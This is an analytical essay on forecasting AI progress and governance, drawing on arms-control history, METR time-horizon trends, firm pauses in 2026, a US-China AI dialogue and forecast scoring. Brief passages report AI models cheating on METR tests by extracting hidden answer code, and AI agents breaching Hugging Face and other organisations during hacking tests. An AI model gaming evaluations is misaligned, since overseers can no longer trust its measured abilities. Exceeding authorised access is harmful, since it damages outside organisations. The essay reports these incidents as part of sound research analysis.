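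In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for advice on governing AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) responded by drawing on the histories of the internet, consumer products and energy. It concludes from the internet's history that early choices about design and governance shape what is possible later. Based on the histories of consumer products and energy, it recommends using industry's expertise while having independent parties verify industry's safety claims.

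They treat historical cases as one source of evidence among several, alongside modelling, simulations and adversarial testing, because the science of evaluating AI is immature. They neither support nor oppose any particular bill. Because current evidence is limited, they also recommend policies that would produce more. A forecaster could still test their claim about early choices. If it is right, a state's later AI laws should mostly extend its first one, with similar definitions and thresholds.

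### Hindsight, convenient cases and long chains

Knowing how a case ended makes it easier to see the evidence that pointed that way, and so to call the outcome overdetermined. One remedy is to pick a date and use only what people knew then. In December 1945, Stalin agreed to create the UN commission, and some influential Americans were considering giving up their country's atomic monopoly. A forecaster might reasonably have given an agreement a modest chance. By the middle of 1946, the American administration had given up hope and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. The case for Zaidi and Dafoe's verdict that the outcome was overdetermined is therefore stronger for the summer of 1946 than for the previous winter.

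People also choose the case or lesson that suits their conclusion. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a campaign group that wants international rules for AI, attributes the Baruch Plan's failure to states' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and cites the SALT agreements as proof that bitter rivals can cooperate. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests instead that targeted, partial controls may be more feasible than a single monopoly on a dangerous technology, but admits uncertainty about which lessons matter most. Hatz's review cites both Boudreaux and colleagues, who warn against proposals that lock in one country's lead, and Emery-Xu and colleagues, who revive the idea of international control.

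All four readings fit the failure of 1946, so we can't use it to decide which is right. A forecaster should write down which cases to study before reading them closely, and include at least one that ended differently. It also helps to ask which cases someone arguing the opposite would cite. Anyone who uses the Baruch Plan to argue that there will be no AI treaty, or SALT to argue that there will be one, should have to explain the other case.

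A forecast that depends on a chain of events, like a detailed scenario, becomes less likely with each uncertain step. Suppose the forecaster expects a treaty to take five steps: an alarming accident, agreement among leaders that the race is dangerous, formal talks, a workable way to inspect, and signatures before the deadline. If each step has a 70% chance given the steps before it, the chain has a 17% chance. For the chain to be more likely than not, each step would need a probability of about 87%.

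The 17% applies only to that route, and there may be others. If a separate route, such as a quiet bargain over trade, had an independent 5% chance of producing the same treaty, the total would be 1 − 0.83 × 0.95, or about 21%. Forecasters who tell only one story can forget that the same outcome could happen in other ways, as well as overrate the story they tell.

### What a code leaves out

The arms control record could code the 1946 and 1964 talks identically, because in both the superpowers discussed limiting a niche technology and did not agree. The narratives add what each side believed, the order of events, and what the negotiators offered and refused. A coder could also find new variables in them, such as the order in which the sides had to make concessions, and then record those variables for every negotiation.

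Detailed case narratives also help a forecaster interpret news. If Vaynman and Volpe are right about 1964, a better way to tell space rockets from missiles might have saved those talks. In 1946, even with better verification, the Soviets would still have faced a rival that kept its bombs until the end, and Stalin might have refused. If engineers announce a reliable way to measure AI training from outside a data centre, the forecaster's estimate of the chance of a treaty should rise a lot for AI rivals in a position like that of 1964, but only slightly for rivals in a position closer to that of 1946.

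## When precedents are few and AI changes quickly

Comparing AI governance with the arms talks of 1946 or 1964 assumes that AI is similar to weapons. Some researchers compare AI with electricity instead, and others think it has no historical precedent. Even a good comparison can mislead, because AI's rate of progress and firms' conduct may change after researchers have measured or classified them.

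### Electricity, weapons or neither

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology" and expect it to change the economy gradually, as electricity did. *AI as Normal Technology* separates the steps between a discovery and its effects. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Firms build it into products, such as code editors. Some people start using the products, and eventually society adapts. A better model speeds up only the beginning of this process. Narayanan sees a big gap between models and products, and warns that testing a model doesn't show whether products built on it are useful.

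The political scientist Jeffrey Ding reaches a similar view from the history of great powers. Electricity is a *general-purpose technology*, meaning that almost every part of the economy can use it. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he argues that technologies have a significant effect only when they spread to their potential users. He told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that the countries that led past industrial revolutions spread general-purpose technologies through their whole economies but did not necessarily monopolise the newest inventions. A forecaster who agrees would watch training programmes and adoption by ordinary firms more closely than record test scores.

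The argument for classing AI with weapons is that a large lead might let one state disable or threaten another. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown security flaws in the major operating systems and web browsers. Governments that fear such a model might keep their own secret, try to steal a rival's, or negotiate limits. States have also cooperated more quietly on weapons. From 1994 to 2007, the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with Russia, in an exchange Ding has studied. That exchange is a closer precedent than the Baruch Plan for forecasting whether rivals will share ways of keeping AI under control.

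*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. One reason to agree is that AI can do some of the research that improves AI, whereas electricity could not do the research that improved generators. But calling AI unprecedented does not give forecasters a base rate. They have to estimate how strong this feedback is, which means relying on the inside view that Kahneman and Tversky warned about.

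### One forecast from several classes

The choice of class matters for both trajectory and governance questions. One trajectory question is whether OpenAI will report, before 1 January 2028, that its agents complete at least 80% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate on such tasks rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. The odds of success therefore grew 3.6-fold in seven months, and they must grow another 7.4-fold for the success rate to reach 80%. At the same pace, that would take 11 months, until September 2027. At half the pace, it would take until August 2028, and the answer would be no.

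Someone who sees AI as a normal technology would expect the slower pace, because the remaining tasks are probably harder to automate. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Someone who sees AI as unprecedented would expect at least the faster pace. Someone who classes AI with weapons would also consider that OpenAI or the government might make the figures secret, in which case the answer would also be no.

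The table applies the three classes to this question and to the earlier one about an inspected treaty between the United States and China before 2037. The percentages are illustrative judgements.

| Class | 80% success by 2028 | Inspected treaty by 2037 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technology | 30%: the remaining tasks are harder | 1%: states seldom try to limit something their whole economy uses |
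| Strategic weapon | 40%: progress may be fast but secret | 6%: similar to the estimates from arms control |
| No precedent | 75%: AI speeds up its own improvement | 10%: a shock might force a deal, though talks may be too slow |

Instead of choosing one row, the forecaster can weight them:

probability = sum of (weight of each class × probability given that class)

On the research question, weights of 40%, 10% and 50% give 0.40 × 30% + 0.10 × 40% + 0.50 × 75%, or about 54%. The weights can differ for the treaty question, because whether states sign a treaty depends heavily on whether governments see AI as a weapon. Weights of 30%, 50% and 20% might suit that question better, and they give about 5%.

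New evidence should change the weights. Suppose OpenAI reports in June 2027 that success has already reached 65%, and the forecaster had given this a 20% chance if AI is a normal technology, 30% if it is a weapon and 60% if it has no precedent. The forecaster multiplies each weight by the matching chance, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The new weights are 20% for a normal technology, 7% for a weapon and 73% for no precedent.

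Weighting prevents a single analogy from deciding the forecast, but it still relies on judgement. The classes also overlap, since nuclear physics produced both bombs and power stations. Adding a class for aircraft would change the average again. The forecaster should publish the whole table, because "54%" alone doesn't show that one view implies 30% and another 75%.

### When the rate of progress changes

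A relation that held in one period may fail in the next, as happened with the model of political instability. For example, the growth rate of METR's time horizon changed while people were using it to make forecasts.

To measure an AI model's time horizon, METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on every task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model doesn't have an even chance on each task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

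*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. Later estimates, such as the one in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), put the doubling time at about four months. The table shows what each rate implies for a model with a starting horizon of five hours.

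| Time ahead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9 hours | 14 hours | 1.6 |
| 12 months | 16 hours | 40 hours | 2.4 |
| 24 months | 54 hours | 320 hours | 5.9 |

After two years, a forecast based on the old rate is too low by a factor of six. The horizon it predicts would have arrived after about 14 months. If growth instead slows to its earlier rate, a forecast that assumes four-month doublings will be too high by a factor of six after two years.

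Ajeya Cotra had to choose between the two rates in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The old rate implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent growth looked faster, she raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. METR soon estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after the previous leader. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged that her forecasts already looked much too conservative.

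She also warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, since its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The two ends are 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress even at the faster rate. At the low end, the model had barely improved on the old record, while at the high end it had already passed her forecast for December. A single measurement this uncertain can't show which rate is right.

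Forecasters can respond by fitting the trend only to recent models, but this leaves fewer data points, and new tests can't always supply more. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available and others needed major changes to the software that runs them. A forecaster who compares the early and late rates is therefore partly comparing two sets of tasks.

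### The limits of tests with long tasks

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using in 2026. Few of those tasks were that long, and METR had to estimate how long many of the long ones take humans because nobody had been timed doing them. Once a model completes nearly all the tasks, little data constrains the upper end of the curve. The 54 and 320 hours in the table are therefore extrapolations to lengths that METR could not have measured with those tasks.

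Some models also cheat. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts. This makes it harder to compare the model with earlier ones, because a change in cheating can look like a change in ability.

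In November 2026, METR updated its tests with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The title of its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also states that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. A forecaster who extends the software trend to all research work would miss this difference.

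### Tests compared with real work

Research inside AI firms provides another check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to 80,000 Hours, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Even if the speed-up stayed constant, the next two years could bring 2.6 to 6 years of progress at the earlier rate.

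METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. He estimated the speed-up at 1.4 times after allowing for that gain. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The report is therefore better treated as the judgement of well-placed experts than as a published measurement.

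The cause of the acceleration matters as much as its size. METR ruled out extra computing power as the explanation, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration. If progress depends on spending, it should slow when budgets stop growing, but if it comes from AI doing research, it could continue or even speed up. Two forecasters who agree on last year's rate could therefore have good reasons to expect different rates next year.

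Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that test scores greatly overstate what AI can do at work. On real tasks inside AI companies, he finds that models succeed 80% of the time only when a task would take a person about nine minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extending METR's series with scores on a broader index gives task lengths 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure.

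OpenAI's figures look very different at a success rate of 50%, since its agents complete 46% of tasks that take people two to four hours. A forecaster who reads only that figure will think AI can nearly do an afternoon's research, while one who reads only Naam's will think it can be trusted with 15 minutes of work.

The difference affects the earlier research question. Going from 16 minutes to just over four hours takes four doublings, so even with one doubling every four months from October 2026, OpenAI's agents would not reach 80% success on four-hour tasks until February 2028, after the deadline. Naam also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Extrapolating the success rate gave September 2027, before the deadline, so the same company's data support both answers. That is a reason to lower the 75% in the table, but not as far as Naam's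 argument alone would suggest, because success on longer tasks has risen quickly.

### The pledges and pauses of 2026

Codes for firms can go out of date even faster than trends. In February 2026, a new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

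Both firms then paused some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company halted part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, after further incidents, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI also abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

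A coder who filled in the same sheet in March and October might have written this:

| Variable | 1 March 2026 | 1 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic pledges to pause without adequate safeguards | No, dropped in February | No |
| Anthropic has paused some training over safety | None found | Yes, for several weeks |
| OpenAI has paused some training over safety | None found | Yes, in August and September |
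| Rival firms have paused under a shared agreement | None found | None found |

A codebook with only one variable, "willing to pause", would probably have changed Anthropic from "no" to "yes" between March and October. It would have omitted that the firm withdrew a promise and then did part of what it had promised. It would also have omitted how limited the pauses were, since halting some training for a few weeks is much less than stopping development until safeguards are ready.

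By late November, the October codes needed another revision. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. That was less than eight weeks after it announced the wider pause. A useful code for a pause therefore needs a start date, an end date and a description of what stopped.

Anthropic's danger threshold shows how a yes-or-no code can change when little else has. The company set the threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, it said its models had not reached that point. METR later calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, and Anthropic then stated in a stock-market filing that it had crossed the threshold, based partly on what it expected from its next models. A coder who recorded 1.97 and the range from 1.3 to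 3 would have seen how easily the answer could change. Whether Anthropic takes the security steps it planned for this point is a separate variable. According to 80,000 Hours, it has said only that it is evaluating the implications.

### From separate pauses to a joint one

The pauses of 2026 are good precedents for forecasting whether a leading firm will pause some training after its own models cause a serious incident. Two firms had such incidents and both paused, so Laplace's rule gives a probability of (2 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 75%. This is probably too high, because news reports may leave out incidents after which a firm kept training.

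These single-firm pauses are much weaker precedents for a coordinated pause. Each firm stopped because of a problem in its own systems, chose how much to stop, and could resume when it liked. In a coordinated pause, a firm with no incident of its own would have to stop because its rivals did, and trust them not to continue in secret. If three firms each spent a tenth of their time paused for unrelated reasons, all three would be paused at once only 0.1% of the time. A joint pause depends on firms responding to one another, and we can't estimate how likely that is by counting separate pauses.

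Some preparations for coordination had begun by early December. Live Science reports that AI executives jointly called for a slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* describes a second essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a five-part plan for legislation, and reports that OpenAI had agreed to admit at least some outside evaluators. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI published a record of its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, and proposed that firms use it to pace their progress together. Rivals need a shared measure to keep to a common pace.

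But a measure still needs someone to check it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that outside evaluators get only the access that company policies allow, although Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, which reviews the forecasts that followed METR's report, describes collective action to slow AI only as a possibility. A coder should therefore record joint pacing as "proposed" and leave "agreed" blank. The next sign to look for is two rival firms publishing the same measure and committing to a limit on it by a stated date.

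### Rules for ageing evidence

The simplest way to avoid explaining a March decision with an October fact is to give every code two dates, one for when the fact was true and one for when somebody last checked it. The coder adds new values without deleting old ones, so a later reader can see what a forecaster knew in March. This makes the dataset larger and slower to use.

Analysts can also treat old codes as uncertain rather than true. If a tenth of the codes for AI firms change each quarter, only 0.9⁴, or 66%, can be expected to hold after a year without checking. Recoding every quarter keeps most of them current, but requires 1,332 checks a year for nine firms and 37 indicators, as in the *AI Safety Index*. A schedule with fewer checks would cover pledges and pauses quarterly and slower variables once a year, and would recode a firm immediately after an incident or a change of policy. The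 wording of each variable should stay the same between rounds.

Giving more weight to recent cases helps when conditions have changed, but it reduces the amount of evidence. Suppose that in the invented record of 40 treaty attempts, the 20 recent ones include one success and the 20 older ones include five. If each older attempt counts for a quarter, the success rate falls from 15% to (1 + 5 × 0.25) / (20 + 20 × 0.25), or 9%. The weighted record holds about as much information as 29 equally weighted cases.

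Recent cases are not always the most similar. If one country had a clear lead in AI, the talks of 1946 might be more relevant than talks between equals in the 1980s, but weighting by date alone would give the 1946 talks less weight. It makes more sense to discount old cases where something that affects the outcome has changed, such as the ease of inspection, than to discount all old cases equally.

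A change in the rate causes less error in a shorter forecast. In the time-horizon table, projections from the two rates differ by a factor of 1.6 after six months and 5.9 after two years. A forecaster can publish six-month estimates and revise them often, but a government that needs several years to build an inspection system still needs a long-range estimate, even if it is uncertain.

For those longer forecasts, the interval has to allow for a change in the growth rate as well as measurement noise. Starting from five hours, a two-year forecast that treats both doubling times as plausible should cover at least 54 to 320 hours, and more if growth might slow further or speed up again. A range that wide may not help anyone choose between two plans, but a forecaster can make it more useful by stating which observation would narrow it. For example, if models reach only nine hours after six months,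 the slower rate becomes more likely, provided that the test is still precise enough to distinguish nine hours from the 14 expected at the faster rate.

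## Combining the two methods and checking the forecast

Counting cases and studying them closely lead to different mistakes, so a forecaster can use each method to check the other. Counting keeps one memorable case from dominating the starting probability, but it ignores differences between cases that were coded the same way. Those differences can be found by studying each case in detail, though this doesn't show how often anything happens.

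Suppose a historian attributes one treaty's success to a crisis, but the table of coded cases shows that talks succeed just as often without one. The forecaster should rely on the table for frequency, then return to the histories to check whether the coders applied "crisis" to very different events, such as a near-war and a budget scandal.

### Using the table to choose the narratives

The political scientist Evan Lieberman set out a procedure for moving between the two methods in *Nested Analysis as a Mixed-Method Strategy for Comparative Research* (2005). In *nested analysis*, the researcher first analyzes all the cases statistically, then chooses which ones to study closely based on how well that analysis explains the outcomes.

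If the statistical model fits well, the researcher studies cases that it predicts correctly and that differ widely on the main explanatory variable. This is to check that the cause worked as the model implies, since a case can have the predicted outcome for an unrelated reason. If the model fits badly, the researcher studies at least one case that it gets wrong to find out why. Sometimes the explanation is peculiar to that case, and the researcher can keep the model. If the explanation points to a missing variable, the researcher codes that variable for every case and runs the analysis again.

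The 13 arms control episodes in the truth table are too few for a regression, but they can help a forecaster choose narratives. Rockets before 1970 are the exception among niche technologies that states had a reason to limit, and the Biological Weapons Convention is the exception among the rest. The forecaster would study both, along with a case that fits the pattern, such as nuclear technology.

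The table lists nuclear technology as a case with an agreement, based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and omits the failure of the Baruch Plan 22 years earlier. A forecast for the next two years should count both that failure and the later success, so the table needs a separate row for each negotiation.

The talks of 1946 and 1964 also suggest coding every case for a new variable, whether one side was clearly ahead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a counterexample to the rule that states won't sign while another state is ahead, because it let five states keep their nuclear weapons while the others renounced them and accepted inspections. The rule might still hold for direct rivals that have no ally's weapons to protect them, but the forecaster should test that narrower version on cases that didn't suggest it.

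Ingo Rohlfing objected in *What You See and What You Get* (2008) that errors in the first analysis carry over into the second. If the model lacks an important variable, the researcher misidentifies the exceptions and studies the wrong cases. This objection applies to the truth table. Without the condition "reason to limit", early firearms and hypersonic vehicles would become exceptions too, and a researcher might look for a hidden obstacle to treaties that nobody wanted. Checking which cases remain exceptions under two or three reasonable models partly protects against this error.

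### A forecast for the end of 2028

Will the United States and China sign a binding, verified limit on frontier AI development before 1 January 2029? Frontier AI means the most capable general models of the time. "Binding" requires a signed text that creates legal duties, "verified" requires some means of checking compliance beyond the other side's word, and "limit" requires a restriction on what developers may build or train. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is binding and the United States has signed it, but it would not qualify because China is not a party and it sets no such limit.

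The forecast starts with the base rate, and each later piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. The yearly rates from the arms control record imply a probability between 0.7% and 1.7% for the period from late September 2026, so the starting estimate is about 1%. That is generous, because the one agreement those rates are based on had no working verification.

The main new evidence is the dialogue on AI that the two governments announced that September. Suppose the forecaster thinks such a dialogue would exist by now in 90% of worlds heading for an agreement and in 30% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3. If the forecaster started at 1%, the odds rise from 1:99 to 3:99, which is a probability of 2.9%. If the forecaster started at 5%, the odds rise from 5:95 to 15:95, or about 14%.

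The 30% deserves the most scrutiny. Rivals often hold talks without agreeing to any limit, as the superpowers did three times over anti-satellite weapons. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation on AI followed until 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. To get a ratio of 9, a forecaster would have to lower the 30% to 10%, which would mean believing that rivals seldom open such a dialogue unless they are heading for a treaty.

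The table shows the final probability for three starting points and three ratios.

| Start | Ratio of 1.5 | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| 5% | 7.3% | 14% | 24% |

In the table, the starting probability affects the answer more than the ratio does, because the highest starting odds are about 17 times the lowest, while the highest ratio is only four times the lowest. Two people who argue about the meaning of the dialogue may therefore be disagreeing mostly about the probability they assigned before it was announced. With strong evidence, the ratio would matter more. A published draft treaty, for example, might justify a ratio of 50, which would raise even a 1% starting probability to 34%.

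The forecast relies mostly on judgment. The dates of past agreements and the existence of the dialogue are facts, but the forecaster chose which technologies resemble AI, which years to count, and both percentages in the ratio. A second forecaster should be able to change any of these choices and redo the arithmetic in a minute.

### What the dialogue has done so far

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Officials held the first session in September as part of their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After a summit in Washington later that month, the governments announced another round for November and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super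 intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry kept the term "artificial intelligence" and said that it respected the American wording (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

The announced aims fall well short of a limit on development. In a speech on 10 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release and to warn each other promptly about serious incidents. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quotes the speech in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo points out that for a warning channel to work, each government would first have to make its own firms report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones warrant a warning. Chris McGuire, a former National Security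 Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship allows.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control and guard against its safety risks, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

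That understanding would not satisfy any part of the question. It covers military use of AI, and developers could comply with it while training anything they liked. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included it. The leaders did issue a declaration with Russia in Shenzhen on reducing nuclear risks, so they could make written commitments when they wanted to. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance on AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

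Trump's remarks on regulating AI are mixed. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a report that he said both leaders want regulations. VOA reports that during the same trip he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Back in Washington he said the two countries could build safeguards together, then added, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). SI is his abbreviation for superintelligence. A leader who sees a race with one winner has the motive that made the Baruch Plan so hard to sell, because any limit would have to settle who keeps a lead and how large it is.

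Other events make a bilateral limit look less likely. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington as tests of the relationship. China also wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, a position its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). It might therefore prefer to negotiate any binding text at the UN.

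As of 24 November, the next round of the China-US AI dialogue was still due that month, according to Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), which proposes discussing what developers must do before they release a system. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as 27 November. A coder should record the round as "scheduled" until somebody publishes an account of it. Trump and Xi are also expected to meet at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*.

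The forecaster might judge the military understanding 1.2 times as likely in a world heading for a limit as in one that is not, and the chip rules 0.8 times as likely. Together these ratios multiply the odds by 0.96, so the estimate stays at about 3%. Applying a separate ratio of 3 to each of the May agreement, the September announcement and the November round would be a mistake, because all three come from one decision to talk. It would multiply the odds by 27 and raise the estimate from 1% to 21%.

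An absence of talks will eventually count as evidence too. Suppose that if a limit is going to be signed by the end of 2028, there is an 80% chance that negotiators will be publicly working on a text by the end of 2027, and that otherwise the chance is 10%. If no such talks have begun by then, the likelihood ratio is 20/90, or 0.22, and the forecast falls from 2.9% to 0.7%. If they have begun, the ratio is 8 and the forecast rises to about 20%. The forecaster should write down these numbers now, before being tempted to explain away a lack of talks.

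### What a single result can settle

On 1 January 2029 the question will have an answer, and the forecaster can compute a Brier score. Over n forecasts, with stated probabilities p and outcomes o, the score is an average:

Brier score = (1/n) × sum of (p − o)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

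If no agreement comes, the 3% forecast scores 0.0009 and the 14% forecast scores 0.0196. The first score is better, but the result was very likely under both forecasts, with probabilities of 97% and 86%. The ratio of those probabilities is only 1.13, so someone who had considered the two forecasters equally reliable should now favour the first by 53% to 47%. If an agreement does come, the forecasts score 0.94 and 0.74. That would be stronger evidence, with a ratio of nearly 5 in favour of the second forecaster, but it would not be proof, since events with a 3% chance sometimes happen.

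If the true chance is 3% on each question, the first forecaster's average score will be better by about 0.012. Scores on individual questions vary so much that it takes roughly 40 independent questions for a gap of that size to reach twice its standard error. Two countries can't have 40 independent chances to sign an AI treaty, so treaties between them won't provide enough questions to tell which forecaster is better.

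The Brier score is also insensitive to differences between probabilities near zero. If the agreement happened, forecasts of 3% and 0.1% would score 0.94 and 0.998, although the odds implied by the first forecast were about 30 times higher. A logarithmic score, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them more, at 3.5 and 6.9. But a single confident mistake can outweigh years of good forecasts, and a forecast of exactly 0% that turns out wrong gets an infinite score.

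Questions with earlier deadlines let a forecaster check accuracy sooner. For example, a forecaster could ask whether the G20 meeting will produce a written text on AI, or whether both governments will have named an office to run the incident channel by July 2027. For each question, the forecaster should score both the base rate and the final forecast. If the final forecasts don't score better on average, the narratives and ratios are adding work without improving accuracy. However, the outcomes of questions about the same two governments tend to be correlated, so 20 such questions may provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent ones.

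### Forecasting the past

*Back-testing* gives more results at once. The forecaster holds back some past cases, forecasts them from the others as if their outcomes were unknown, and then scores the forecasts.

The 13 arms control episodes allow a small version of this, in which the forecaster predicts each episode from the other 12. The simplest method applies Laplace's rule to all 12. A second method applies it only to those in the same group as the episode being predicted, where one group is niche technologies that states had a reason to limit and the other is everything else. The last column shows the second method with the groups redrawn each time from the 12 remaining episodes, using the same 75% cut-off as before.

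| Held-back episodes | All 12 episodes | Fixed groups | Groups redrawn each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agreements on distinguishable, niche technologies | 43% | 71% | 71% |
| 3 agreements on indistinguishable, niche technologies | 43% | 71% | 33% |
| Rockets until 1970 (no agreement) | 50% | 86% | 86% |
| Biotechnology from 1953 (agreement) | 43% | 13% | 13% |
| 6 other episodes without an agreement | 50% | 25% | 25% |
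| Average Brier score | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Most of the improvement from the coded variables disappears when the groups are redrawn without the held-back episode. The score falls from 0.29 to 0.18 with fixed groups, but only to 0.26 with redrawn ones, which is slightly worse than answering 50% every time. The researcher drew the fixed groups after seeing all 13 outcomes, so each held-back episode had helped to shape the rule that predicted it. When nuclear technology is held back and the groups are redrawn, for example, only two of the three remaining episodes in its row ended in agreement. That is 67%, below the cut-off, so the rule no longer covers nuclear technology and gives it a 33% chance.

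Even the last column makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are. Vaynman and Volpe knew the outcomes when they coded the technologies. Some episodes also share a technology, so the forecaster should hold back both periods of rockets together. A real forecaster also can't use later cases to predict earlier ones. A stricter test would make forecasts as of 1970 using only the cases known by then, as Goldstone and colleagues did year by year for political crises.

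### Keeping the ending hidden

The forecaster can reduce the first of those problems by separating the work, as in the stricter version of Sinick's procedure, and by removing names that would identify a case. Afterwards, the coders say whether they recognised the case and how they think it ended. Suppose 90% of the coders who recognised the 1964 missile talks rated rockets as indistinguishable, but only 60% of the others did. Some of that gap may come from better knowledge of rockets, but some probably comes from knowing that the talks failed. The forecaster should therefore run the back-test with each group's codes.

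A language model given a disguised file about a financier, a veto and a monopoly on a new weapon may identify the Baruch Plan from those details alone. Telling the model to ignore what it knows does not guarantee that it will. Asking it how the talks ended before it makes a forecast catches the obvious cases of recall, but a model may fail to recall a fact when asked, and the fact may still bias its probability estimate.

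The safest test uses events that happened after the model's training data ends. ForecastBench, which Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024, goes further by using only questions about events whose outcomes nobody knows when the forecasts are submitted. A forecaster could do something similar with the dialogue by ending the file on 18 November 2026 and asking whether the written statements from Shenzhen would include an agreement on military AI. Any model that finished training before that date would have to forecast the answer.

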